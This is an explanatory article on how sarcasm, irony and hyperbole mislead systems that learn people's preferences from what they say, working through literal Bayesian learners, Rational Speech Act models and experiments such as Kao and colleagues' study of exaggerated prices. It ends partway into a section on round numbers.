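# Irony, hyperbole and sarcasm in learning preferences from what people say

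## Exaggeration, irony and sarcasm, and the assumption that people say what they want

Preference learning from language is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say. Software that plans, recommends or acts for someone needs to do this, and it usually starts by taking people at their word. This is often unreliable in ordinary conversation. Suppose an assistant proposes a flight that leaves at five in the morning, and three users dislike the idea equally. One says sincerely, "I don't like flights that leave before seven." Another exaggerates, "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon." The third says sarcastically, "Five in the morning. Lovely, just what I was hoping for." A human travel agent would probably hear the same complaint from all three, but only the first user states it directly. Taken literally, the second user would rather walk to Lisbon than take the flight, and the third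 is pleased with it.

The Lisbon remark is hyperbole, a deliberate overstatement that usually expresses a feeling about the facts. Understatement deliberately says less than the facts warrant, as when someone calls a very drunk man "a bit tipsy" (Gibbs and Colston, *Irony and Thought*). In verbal irony, a speaker seems to express the opposite of their intended evaluation. Sarcasm is verbal irony used to criticise or mock, as when a passenger says "great service!" on finding that the airline has lost his luggage (Skalicky, *Verbal Irony Processing*). Irony can also express praise through negative wording, as when someone says "you are so selfish" to a friend who volunteers at an animal shelter, but Giora (1998), in *Irony*, notes that such remarks are rare. Irony therefore makes positive wording less reliable than negative wording as evidence for a preference learner.

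Hyperbole exaggerates how far something departs from expectations, while irony reverses the direction of the departure, and a listener cannot tell from the words alone which one is meant. Nouwen (2024), in *Meiosis and hyperbole as scalar phenomena*, imagines a host who expected about 30 guests, got 58, and worries that his party was a failure. A guest tells him, "There were a hundred people in your living room." This is hyperbole, because more people came than he expected and she exaggerates the difference. Another host also expected 30, but got 20 and boasts of his success. If a guest says the same sentence to him in a mocking tone, it is ironic, because it implies that more people came than he expected when fewer did. (Nouwen calls this use strong meiosis, from the rhetorical term for understatement.) Nouwen tests for the difference by adding "... Not!" to the sentence. The mocking guest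 can add it and still make her point, but the reassuring guest would ruin hers.

Exaggeration, irony and sarcasm differ from lying because a liar wants the hearer to believe something the liar thinks is false, whereas the user who says they would sooner walk to Lisbon expects the assistant not to take the claim literally. They also differ from honest mistakes. A user may sincerely say that she hates sleeper trains without having tried one, and then sleep soundly on her first. Nouwen distinguishes truth, which is agreement with the facts, from truthfulness, which is agreement with what the speaker believes. The woman on the sleeper train was truthful but wrong. A statement can also be true without being truthful, as when someone who thinks that Paris is the capital of Italy gives a quiz contestant the answer "Rome" to make him lose.

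A nonliteral remark can also be true. "That could have gone better" is true when someone says it after everything has gone wrong. Skalicky describes a friend in a cinema who says, while a stranger taps at a bright phone, "I sure love it when people turn off their phones during a movie!" The sentence states her preference accurately. It is ironic because she sounds content with what is going on in front of her. A system that checked only whether her words fitted her tastes would miss the complaint.

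### How often people speak this way, and why

Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between college students and their friends and found ironic language in 8% of conversational turns. That figure combines sarcasm, hyperbole, understatement, rhetorical questions and jocularity (friendly teasing), so it is not a rate for sarcasm or exaggeration alone. Researchers still disagree about grouping these forms. Gibbs and Colston allow irony to serve as an umbrella term for all five, while Wilson, in *Irony, Hyperbole, Jokes and Banter*, argues that hyperbole, understatement and banter are not inherently ironic.

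An experiment in D'Arcey (2020), *Evidence for Diverse Forms of Sarcasm*, produced a much higher figure. Pairs of students who didn't know each other talked for ten minutes about photographs of badly dressed celebrities. Each student then watched the recording alone and marked where they had been sarcastic and where they thought their partner had been. The 39 pairs in the analysis produced about one sarcastic remark a minute. The researchers chose the topic to draw out sarcasm and excluded the five pairs in which someone had marked no sarcastic remarks, so this rate doesn't represent everyday conversation.

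In that experiment, only 20.2% of 752 separate reports of sarcasm matched a report by the other person in the conversation, and outside observers who had both video and transcript did not agree well either. People who marked a lot of sarcasm in their own talk also marked a lot in their partner's (a correlation of 0.55), but what they marked in the partner bore no relation to what the partner had marked (0.01). People's counts of sarcasm therefore seem to partly reflect their own habits. Earlier studies that D'Arcey reviews disagree widely on how well sarcasm gets across. In one, people emailed each other sincere and sarcastic comments on set topics; the senders expected about 97% of them to be understood correctly, and 85% were. In another, on a fashion forum, readers matched posters on sarcastic intent less than 10% of the time. The forum posts were spontaneous, so they are closer to how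 people write when nobody has asked them to be sarcastic. D'Arcey also cites an experiment in which people used more irony when typing to each other than face to face, which may be relevant to assistants that people mostly type to. However, all these studies measured people addressing other people, who may well exaggerate at a different rate when addressing software.

People may use irony partly out of politeness. Giora reports experiments in which people judged "How terribly fast you are", said to someone who had just lost a race, less aggressive than "How terribly slow you are". But she also reports experiments in which irony sharpened condemnation, so the softening effect is in doubt. Irony is also deniable, because a speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant the literal words. It can also contrast what happened with what should have happened, as when someone says "lovely weather"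 in a hailstorm. D'Arcey adds that sarcasm can help people confirm a shared outlook, since a sarcastic remark works only on someone who already sees the matter as the speaker does. Hyperbole conveys strong feeling where a measured statement would sound lukewarm.

Exaggeration, irony and sarcasm are ways of passing judgement, and a preference learner tries to learn people's judgements. If it discarded every remark that sounds exaggerated or sarcastic, it would lose some of the strongest opinions its users express.

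### From words to reward weights

To say exactly what taking people at their word amounts to, it helps to write the learner down. Describe each outcome by a few features. For a flight these might be whether it leaves before seven and what it costs. A person's reward weights are numbers for how much she likes or dislikes each feature, and the value of an outcome to her is the weighted sum

R(outcome) = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + ...

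where the f's are the features and the w's the weights. If every extra hundred euros has a weight of −2, then a weight of −1 on early departure means that she would pay up to 50 euros more to leave later. A weight of −4 means that she would pay up to 200.

The weights are hidden. The learner never observes them, only what the person says, and it starts from a prior: the probabilities it assigns to the possible weights before hearing the statement. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a person with given weights w would utter the words u. Bayes' rule combines the two:

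P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × P(u | w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the learner rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The learner learns from a person's words only through the likelihood, the probability that she would say them given her weights. If she were equally likely to say "I don't like early flights" whatever her weights, the likelihood would cancel and the learner would end with its prior. The likelihood also depends on how she speaks. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that she likes early flights, and she then says "Lovely, a five o'clock flight." If she nearly always says what she means, she might say this with probability 0.9 when she likes such flights and 0.1 when she does not, which raises the learner's probability that she likes them to 0.9. If she nearly always says the reverse, the two likelihoods swap and the learner's probability falls to 0.1.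 The sentence alone cannot distinguish a sincere person who likes early flights from a sarcastic one who dislikes them. To tell them apart, the learner needs an assumption about how people speak or other evidence, such as the flights they go on to book.

One choice of likelihood is the literal-truth assumption, which is that a speaker's statement is literally true, or that she believes it is. In its simplest form, the likelihood is the same positive number for all weights that make the statement true and zero for all others. A literal learner updates its estimate of a person's preferences as if this assumption held. Suppose it considers four possible weights on early departure, +1, 0, −1 and −4, with prior probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The person says, "I don't like flights that leave before seven." This is false at +1 and 0, so the learner rules out those weights and rescales the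 remaining probabilities to 0.6 for −1 (mild dislike) and 0.4 for −4 (strong dislike).

One advantage of assuming that people say what they want is that it requires only the dictionary meaning of a sentence, not a theory of the speaker. The assumption is also usually close to correct, if talk among friends is any guide, since 92% of the turns in Gibbs's recordings contained none of the five forms he counted. And people expect something like it of each other. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow a maxim of truthfulness. On his account, even irony depends on a general expectation of truth, because an ironist conveys her meaning by breaking the maxim so openly that the hearer notices.

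### Listeners who reason about speakers

Even when everyone is sincere, the fixed-number likelihood fails to account for what else the speaker could have said. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models do account for this. They are probabilistic models in which a listener reasons about a speaker who chooses words to inform a listener. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the basic version in three steps. In these steps, s stands for the state of the world that the speaker wants to convey.

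The literal listener, L0, takes every statement as true. It keeps the states in which u holds and discards the rest:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × True(u, s)

where True(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if not. The speaker, S1, knows the state and favours words that would lead the literal listener to it, less some cost C(u) for words that are long or awkward:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

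This is a softmax rule. It turns scores into probabilities, so that better words are likelier but not certain. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best available words. Finally the pragmatic listener, L1, asks why the speaker chose these words, and runs the speaker's rule backwards by Bayes' rule:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the chain with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and says one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All words take equal effort to say, α is 1, and each object is equally likely beforehand. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" would always identify it and "blue" would do so only half the time, so she says "circle" with probability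 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she says each with probability 1/2. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener compares the 1/2 for the blue square with the 1/3 for the blue circle and scales them to sum to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". It would favour the circle instead if it had initially thought the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the square.

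The pragmatic listener becomes a preference learner when the states it infers are reward weights. Suppose a user can say either "I don't like early flights", which is true of both mild and strong dislike, or "I can't stand early flights", which is true only of strong dislike. Here "don't like" corresponds to "blue" and "can't stand" to "circle". A user with a strong dislike would use the milder sentence only a third of the time, while a user with a mild dislike would always use it, since the stronger sentence would be false. With the same prior as before, a pragmatic learner that hears the milder sentence assigns a probability of about 0.82 to mild dislike. The literal learner's figure was 0.6, and the pragmatic learner's is higher only because it takes into account that the user didn't choose the stronger sentence.

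The basic model still builds the literal-truth assumption into its speaker. When the literal listener considers all states equally likely beforehand, the speaker's rule for choosing words splits into three factors, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims: whether the words are true, how few states they are true of, and how little effort they take to say. Changing α changes the weight of the last two factors but not the first. If a sentence is false, the literal listener assigns probability zero to the state the speaker has in mind. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never says it, and the model cannot give a nonliteral reading to words that are literally false. If a user says "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon", the pragmatic listener can only look for weights at which the user really would prefer to walk there.

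## What a learner concludes when it takes such remarks literally

Software that takes remarks literally can learn a good deal about what people want. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns reward weights from ordinary chat messages and was tested with live users. The system scores how positive or negative a message sounds and treats the score as a measure of how much the user likes something. This method is simple enough that one can calculate how sarcasm and exaggeration would affect it.

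The messages came from a two-player game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3, while for another the same colours and shapes had quite different values. After each round the teacher sent the learner chat messages and could write anything. Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each, which produced 1,040 messages. They then replaced the human learner with software.

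### From a chat message to a weight

The software first gives each message a sentiment score, using the program described in *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). The program has a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4, and "great" scored 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program looks up the words in a message and then applies five rules, none of which covers sarcasm. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" move the score further from zero, the part of a sentence after "but" counts for more, and a negation such as "not" flips the sign. The result lies between −1 and 1, and Sumers and colleagues multiply it by 30.

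Next the software works out what the message is about. Praise or criticism such as "good job" refers to the objects the learner has just collected. A description refers to the colours or shapes it names, and an instruction refers to the corner of the screen it mentions. These are some of the messages from the game, with their scores:

| Message | What it refers to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | the objects just collected | +17 |
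| "Top left would have been better" | the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | the objects just collected | −10 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | yellow objects | −16 |

Finally, the software fits the reward weights by Bayesian linear regression. It assumes that each score is a weighted sum plus some random error:

score = f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + ... + noise

Here the w's are the teacher's reward weights, and each f is the share of the message's target that has that feature. If the teacher wrote "good job" after the learner collected three pink squares and one blue circle, f would be 0.75 for pink squares and 0.25 for blue circles. The software starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for every weight. After each message, it uses Bayes' rule to shift its estimates of the weights towards values that would explain the score.

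Sumers and colleagues call this the "literal" model and compare it with two others. One is a small neural network trained on the human pairs' messages to predict the weights directly from the words and the objects collected. The other, which they call "pragmatic", is the literal model with two fixed rules added. Unlike the pragmatic listener in an RSA model, it does not reason about why a speaker chose her words. The first rule counts a neutral message as +15, because teachers often wrote just "pink circles" when they meant that pink circles were good. After every update, the second rule marks down all the features the message did not mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters.

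For the live test, 148 new participants each taught one of the three models. The literal model earned 34.7% of the highest possible score on average, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic model 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The researchers estimated the pragmatic model's lead over the literal one at 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. They found no clear difference between the literal model and the network.

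We can infer little about sarcastic users from these results. Sumers and colleagues never mention sarcasm, irony or exaggeration, and they did not count nonliteral messages. There may have been a few, because some teachers grew frustrated with partners who didn't listen, and the researchers kept their frustrated messages in the data. However, teachers could earn a bonus that depended on the learner's score, so they had a reason to write clearly.

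The pragmatic model's two rules would not help with nonliteral remarks and could make the errors worse. "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon" contains no obvious word of praise or blame, so the scorer would probably rate it neutral, and the first rule would then give this strong complaint a score of +15. After a sarcastic "lovely, pink circles", the model would raise the weight on pink circles and lower the weights on everything else. The neural network could in principle learn sarcasm from examples, but it mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training messages, and sarcastic ones may have been even rarer. It would also interpret a sincere and a sarcastic "great job" the same way if the learner had collected the same objects.

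### One sarcastic remark

Sumers and colleagues introduce their method with a household robot whose owner wants it to charge in the living room. She might say "Great job" sincerely if she finds it there, or sarcastically if she finds it in the kitchen. After the sarcastic remark, the literal model would apply the positive score to what the robot had just done and infer that she wants it to charge in the kitchen. A chat system that used the sentiment of users' replies as a reward would make the same mistake.

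An illustration shows how long the mistake can last. Suppose a user's true weight on early flights is −10, and the learner starts with an estimate of 0. The prior variance, which measures how unsure the learner is at the start, is 100. The noise variance, which measures how far it expects a score to stray from the true weight, is also 100. Because the two are equal, the starting estimate counts for as much as one remark with a score of zero. After n remarks about early flights, then,

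estimate = (sum of the scores) / (n + 1)

The user's first remark, "Five in the morning, excellent", is sarcastic but scores +17, as "Keep it up excellent" did in the game. The estimate moves to 17/2, or +8.5. After that she complains sincerely, and each complaint scores −10, as "Not a good move" did. Two complaints make the estimate negative, but it takes 35 in all to bring it to −9. If she had been sincere from the start, nine would have been enough. Each further sarcastic remark would require 26 more complaints to reach −9.

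The variances in this illustration make the learner fairly cautious. Sumers and colleagues used a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 1/2, so their learner gave each remark much more weight. With those settings, the same sarcastic remark would move the estimate to about +16.7. The user would then need 27 sincere complaints to bring the estimate to −9, whereas one would be enough without the sarcastic remark.

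The learner would also have high confidence in its wrong estimate. After that one remark, the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 0.7, so the true weight of −10 would be nearly forty standard deviations away. In this kind of regression, the uncertainty depends on how many remarks the learner has received about each feature, not on whether those remarks agree.

A scorer that recognised sarcasm would prevent some of these errors, since the regression would then receive a negative score. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which a sentiment classifier gained 4% in accuracy when it took sarcasm into account. But sarcasm can't always be recognised from the text alone. Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, in *Exploring the Realization of Irony in Twitter Data*, describe a tweet that praises the atmosphere at a football ground, in which only the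 hashtag "#not" shows that the writer is being ironic. They also discuss someone who writes "Yay, I can't wait" about a root canal. Readers recognise that as irony because they know hardly anyone looks forward to a root canal. Such knowledge is less help with the remark about five in the morning, because some people do like early flights.

### Exaggeration and trade-offs

Hyperbole usually inflates the size of a weight without changing its sign, and VADER's rules pass the inflation on. Hutto and Gilbert asked people to rate tweets with and without various kinds of emphasis, and found that capital letters raised the perceived intensity by 0.73 points on average and a single exclamation mark by 0.29. They built these amounts into the program. This makes sense for measuring how strongly a message comes across, and VADER's scores for tweets match the average human rating about as closely as a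 single person's ratings do. But how strongly a complaint comes across is a poor guide to how much the speaker would give up to avoid the problem.

Exaggeration does harm when people exaggerate some preferences more than others. Take the earlier traveller with weights of −1 on early departure and −2 on every extra hundred euros, who would pay up to 50 euros more to leave later. If she exaggerates both fourfold, the learner infers weights of −4 and −8, which still make a later flight worth 50 euros. But she may exaggerate only her dislike of early departures. The learner then infers −4 and −2, and will spend up to 200 euros of her money on a later flight when she would pay only 50. More remarks won't correct this if she always exaggerates that dislike fourfold, because the estimate will settle at four times the true weight.

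### Ruling out the truth

The regression never excludes a weight, because a bell curve gives every value a probability above zero. A literal learner that gives false statements a likelihood of zero can permanently exclude the true weight. In the earlier example, the learner's possible weights on early departure were +1, 0, −1 and −4, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the true weight is −4, and the user says sarcastically, "I love flights that leave before seven." This is true only at +1, so the learner becomes certain of +1. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight's current probability by the likelihood of the new remark, so once the probability of −4 is zero, no later remark can raise it.

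If the user then says sincerely that she doesn't like early flights, her statement is false under the only weight left. Every weight now has probability zero, so the learner cannot rescale the probabilities to add up to one. "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon" would cause the same failure on its own, since presumably none of the four weights is low enough to make the walk preferable. If the learner had also considered a weight of −1,000, with a prior probability of one in a million, this remark would make it certain that −1,000 was correct.

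One repair is to allow for some false statements. Suppose the learner uses a likelihood of 0.95 for a true statement and 0.05 for a false one. After the sarcastic "I love flights that leave before seven", it gives a weight of +1 a probability of about 0.68. After the sincere complaint, this falls to 0.16, and the two negative weights together have a probability of about 0.8. This learner can therefore recover, but it still assumes that a false statement is equally likely whatever the user's preferences are, when the likelihood of a false sarcastic statement depends on those preferences.

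### Why sarcasm does not average out

Random errors matter less as evidence accumulates, because an error that makes one score too high tends to offset another that makes one too low. Sarcasm pushes the estimate for a given feature in the same direction every time. Suppose that a user's true weight on a feature is w, and that a fraction p of her remarks are mirrored, meaning that they score −w where a sincere remark would score w. The average score is then

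(1 − p) × w + p × (−w) = (1 − 2p) × w

As the remarks accumulate, the starting estimate stops mattering and the learned weight approaches this average. If one remark in ten is mirrored, a true weight of −10 is learned as −8, and more remarks don't correct the error. If half are mirrored, the learned weight is zero, and if more than half are, it has the wrong sign. A higher noise variance would make the learner rely less on each remark, so it would approach the same wrong value more slowly.

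Real sarcastic remarks may also be more strongly worded than sincere ones. Van Hee and colleagues cite a study of Dutch tweets in which intensifying words were strong predictors of irony. If sarcastic remarks score +17 and sincere ones −10, as in the illustration above, the average is −10 + 27p, where p is the proportion of remarks that are sarcastic. The average reaches zero when 37% of the remarks are sarcastic. If more than about one remark in 27 is sarcastic, the estimate settles above −9.

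Misspecification, a mismatch between the speaker a learner assumes and the one it hears, is not always so harmful. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make when it learns a person's goals from their behaviour. It can take someone literally who is trying to teach it, or it can treat someone who is simply pursuing their own goal as a teacher. The paper proves that the second mistake always leads to worse results, but the proof assumes a teacher who chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A sarcastic speaker relies on a listener who won't take her literally, so the proof doesn't justify literal learning here.

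If people were equally sarcastic about everything, all the weights would shrink by the same factor, and the learner would still rank outcomes correctly as long as people meant the opposite of what they said in fewer than half their remarks. But people seem to be sarcastic mainly about what they dislike. Giora noted that people rarely use negative wording to praise ironically, and *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) likewise describes positive words with a negative meaning as the most common form of sarcasm on Twitter.

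Product reviews point the same way. Filatova (2012) asked crowd workers to find pairs of Amazon reviews of the same product, one ironic and one not. *An Impact Analysis of Features in a Classification Approach to Irony Detection* (Buschmeier, Cimiano and Klinger, 2014) reports the star ratings of the collected reviews. Of the 437 ironic reviews, 262 gave one star and 114 gave five. Of the 817 others, 64 gave one star and 605 gave five. Because the workers looked for irony, the collection is not a random sample and cannot show how often reviewers are ironic. Some of the five-star ironic reviews may not be favourable, since Buschmeier and colleagues note that people ironically give high ratings to funny or odd products.

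Sarcasm about only some features of a choice can change what a learner decides. Suppose a traveller has a weight of −10 on leaving before seven and +8 on arriving in time for lunch. A flight that does both is worth −2 to her, so she would rather not take it. If one in five of her remarks about early departures is mirrored, and none of her remarks about lunch, the learner estimates the weights as −6 and +8. It values the flight at +2 and books it. If she were equally sarcastic about both, it would estimate −6 and +4.8 and correctly turn the flight down. If she responds to the booking with another "excellent", the estimate for early departures will rise further.

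If p were known, a learner could undo the shrinkage by dividing its estimate by 1 − 2p. But p probably differs from person to person, and if people are mostly sarcastic about what they dislike, it also depends on the weight the learner is trying to estimate. The learner therefore has to estimate the weight and the chance of sarcasm together, which requires an explicit model of how the speaker chooses her words. Buschmeier and colleagues' results suggest how hard this could be from text alone. They scored their irony classifiers on F1, a measure that penalises both missed irony and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A classifier given only the star rating scored 71.7, while the best one given only the words of the review scored 68.8. The exact figures partly reflect how the workers chose the reviews. Still, the most useful single clue to irony was how much the reviewer liked the product,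 which is what a preference learner is trying to estimate.

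## Modelling exaggeration as a way to express feeling

Exaggeration is easier to model than sarcasm, because it inflates a feeling without reversing it. But the basic RSA model cannot handle it, because its speaker never says anything false. If a sentence u is false in state s, the literal listener, the speaker and the pragmatic listener arrive at these probabilities in turn:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × 0 = 0

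S1(u | s) ∝ L0(s | u)^α × exp(−α × C(u)) = 0

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s) = 0

The middle line is the speaker's rule from before, rewritten using exp(α × log x) = x^α. The result holds for any prior, any costs and any α above zero, provided the speaker had something true to say instead. Adding more layers of reasoning doesn't help, because a speaker who reasoned about the pragmatic listener would see that u has no chance of conveying s and would avoid it too.

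*Non-literal interpretation of number words* (Franke, 2018) states the same problem in two lines, and *(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves it in general. Background knowledge cannot stop the basic pragmatic listener from taking an exaggeration literally. If a buyer says that her new kettle cost 10,000 dollars, the listener must conclude that it did, however unlikely that price was under its prior.

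### Adding feelings and questions

In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) removed this obstacle with two changes to the basic model. They studied prices because number words have precise literal meanings, which makes it easy to tell when a statement is false and by how much.

Their first change was to add affect, the speaker's feeling about a state of affairs. A state is now a pair (s, a), where s is the price and a is 1 if the buyer finds it annoyingly expensive and 0 if she does not. The words "10,000 dollars" mention no feeling, but people know that high prices tend to annoy buyers. A literal listener who believes the stated price therefore also learns something about the buyer's feeling:

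L0(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if u names the price s, and 0 otherwise

Their second change was to make the listener uncertain about the question under discussion, meaning what the speaker wants to tell the listener about. She may want to convey the price, her feeling about it, or both. As Scontras and colleagues explain, each question divides the possible states into groups, and the speaker only cares whether the listener infers the right group. If the question is how she feels, all the states in which she is annoyed form one group, whatever the price.

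Write q for the question and q(s, a) for its answer in the state (s, a). The speaker's rule becomes

S1(u | s, a, q) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(q(s, a) | u) − C(u)))

Here L0(q(s, a) | u) is the total probability that the literal listener gives to all states with the right answer. Kao and colleagues set α to 1. The pragmatic listener doesn't know which question the speaker has in mind, so it adds up the possibilities:

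L1(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(q) × S1(u | s, a, q)

where the sum runs over the questions. The zero-probability proof no longer goes through. A buyer who paid 50 dollars and is annoyed can say "10,000 dollars" if she only wants to convey her annoyance, because a literal listener who believed her would conclude that she was annoyed. That listener would be wrong about the price, but the price was not what she wanted to convey.

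Both changes are necessary. If the model included feelings but the question was always about the price, or always about both price and feeling, "10,000 dollars" could never convey the right answer when the kettle cost 50. If the model included several questions but no feelings, the questions could only be about the price, more or less exactly, and "10,000" might then mean 10,001 but never 50. The listener must also be uncertain which question the speaker is answering, because a listener who assumed that every remark was about feelings would learn very little about the price from a buyer who reported it honestly.

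### An illustration with two prices

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a kettle costs either 50 or 10,000 dollars, with prior probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. A buyer is annoyed with probability 0.2 if she paid 50 and 0.9 if she paid 10,000. She can say "50" or "10,000", with no penalty for either, and α is 1. The question she is answering is equally likely to be what she paid or how she feels.

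If the question is about the price, she always states it correctly. If it is about her feeling, she chooses between the two numbers in proportion to the probability a literal listener would assign to that feeling after hearing each one. The listener would assign annoyance a probability of 0.9 after "10,000" and 0.2 after "50", so if she is annoyed, she says "10,000" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. The listener's probabilities that she is not annoyed are 0.1 and 0.8, so if she is not annoyed, she says "10,000" with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11.

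The pragmatic listener hears "10,000" and considers the four possible states:

| State | Prior probability | Chance of "10,000" if the question is price | Chance of "10,000" if the question is feeling | Probability after hearing "10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid 50, annoyed | 0.1998 | 0 | 0.82 | 64.4% |
| Paid 50, not annoyed | 0.7992 | 0 | 0.11 | 35.0% |
| Paid 10,000, annoyed | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.6% |
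| Paid 10,000, not annoyed | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.04% |

The listener assigns a probability of about 99% to a price of 50 dollars, and its probability that the buyer is annoyed rises from 20% to about 65%. It also becomes almost certain that she was talking about her feeling. A literal listener would be certain that she paid 10,000 dollars.

Allowing for false statements would not achieve this on its own. The earlier repair for the literal learner gave true statements a likelihood of 0.95 and false ones 0.05. With the same priors, that learner would also conclude that the kettle probably cost 50 dollars, but its estimate of the probability that the buyer was annoyed would only rise to about 21%. It treats a false price as a random slip that either an annoyed or a contented buyer could make.

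The listener's interpretation of the price depends mostly on its beliefs about what kettles cost. If one kettle in ten cost 10,000 dollars, it would give 50 dollars a probability of only about 57%, and a listener with no idea what kettles cost would mostly take the remark literally. Its beliefs about what the buyer wants to convey matter less here. Even if it thought there was only a 5% chance that she wanted to convey her feeling, it would still give 50 dollars a probability of about 93%, because a 10,000-dollar kettle is so unlikely.

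The listener's inference about feeling depends on other assumptions. If cheap and expensive kettles annoyed people equally often, the listener would still conclude that the buyer paid 50 dollars, but it would learn nothing about her mood. The inference also depends on α, which measures how reliably speakers choose the best words. Raising α from 1 to 2 leaves the probability of a 50-dollar price at about 99% but raises the probability of annoyance from 65% to 94%. A learner therefore needs a good estimate of α to infer how people feel, even when the facts are not in doubt.

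To learn a person's preferences from her feelings, a system also has to know what the feelings are about. The literal listener assigns a 90% probability to the buyer being annoyed, but it attributes her annoyance to a price that would annoy nearly anyone, so it learns almost nothing about how much she in particular minds spending money. The pragmatic listener concludes that she is probably annoyed at having paid 50 dollars, which would annoy only one buyer in five. That is evidence that her reward weight on price is unusually negative.

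### Tests on kettles, watches and laptops

Kao and colleagues tested the model on electric kettles, watches and laptops, using people recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The ten prices were 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, plus a slightly different "sharp" price for each, such as 51 or 1,001.

The researchers first measured the priors, rather than guess what people know about prices, using two groups of thirty participants who read nothing that a buyer had said. The first group rated how likely someone was to buy each item at each price, on a slider from "impossible" to "extremely likely". The researchers rescaled the ratings for each item to add up to one and used the averages as P(s). The second group read that someone had paid a certain price and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. The researchers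 used the averages of these ratings as P(a | s).

The kettle figures appear in *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, a chapter of an online textbook on RSA models. A price of 50 dollars had a probability of 0.42, and a price of 10,000 dollars had a probability of 0.008. The chance that the buyer found the kettle too expensive rose from 0.32 at 50 dollars to 0.79 at 500 and 0.99 at 10,000.

*Understanding Hyperbole using RSA*, a tutorial for the probabilistic programming language Pyro, uses these figures in a simple version of the model with three equally likely questions (price, feeling, and both), no utterance costs and an α of 1. For "10,000", this version gives a less clear-cut result than the two-price example. The probability of annoyance rises from 42% to about 95%, but the listener still gives the literal price a probability of about 24%. The measured priors imply that about 2%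 of kettles cost 10,000 dollars or more, which is surely too high and probably comes from asking people to rate every price separately on a slider.

In the main experiment, 120 participants read short scenes in which a friend asks a buyer whether an item was expensive and the buyer answers, for example, "It cost 1,000 dollars." They rated how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive, then how likely each of the ten prices was to be the real one. The less plausible a stated price was for an item, the more participants read it as an exaggeration. They were more likely to read "1,000 dollars" as an exaggeration for a kettle than for a laptop, as the model predicted.

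Across all combinations of item, statement and possible price, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.968 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. This is a close match for a model whose price information came from other people, but two features of the comparison make it less impressive than it looks.

Kao and colleagues adjusted the model's probabilities before comparing them with the ratings, because people tend to avoid the ends of a slider. They raised each probability to the power 0.25, a value chosen to fit the data, and rescaled the results. This flattens the predictions a great deal. In the two-price example, it would turn the listener's 99% for a 50-dollar kettle into about 78%. The experiment therefore supports the order and pattern of the model's predictions more than their exact size, and a preference learner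 that combines evidence by Bayes' rule would use the unflattened probabilities.

A correlation can also be high while individual predictions are some way off. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared Kao and colleagues' predicted probabilities with those from the same human data and found an average gap of 0.0436. The probabilities of the ten prices add up to 1, so they average only 0.1. An error of about 0.04 is small for a price that most people favour, but large for one that few people consider.

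The fit hardly depends on the other value that Kao and colleagues adjusted, the extra effort of saying a sharp number. Any ratio between 1.1 and 3.7 for the effort of saying a sharp number relative to a round one gave a correlation about as high as the best one, 0.974. Kao and colleagues used 3.4 because it best reproduced how people read round numbers. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) later used the model as a benchmark for language models in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They fitted it again with human priors and settled on a ratio of 1.2 and a power of 0.44.

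### Round numbers

People tend to read round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. If a friend says she waited 30 minutes for a table, she probably means about 30, but if she says 32, she probably means exactly 32. Linguists call the approximate reading a pragmatic halo.

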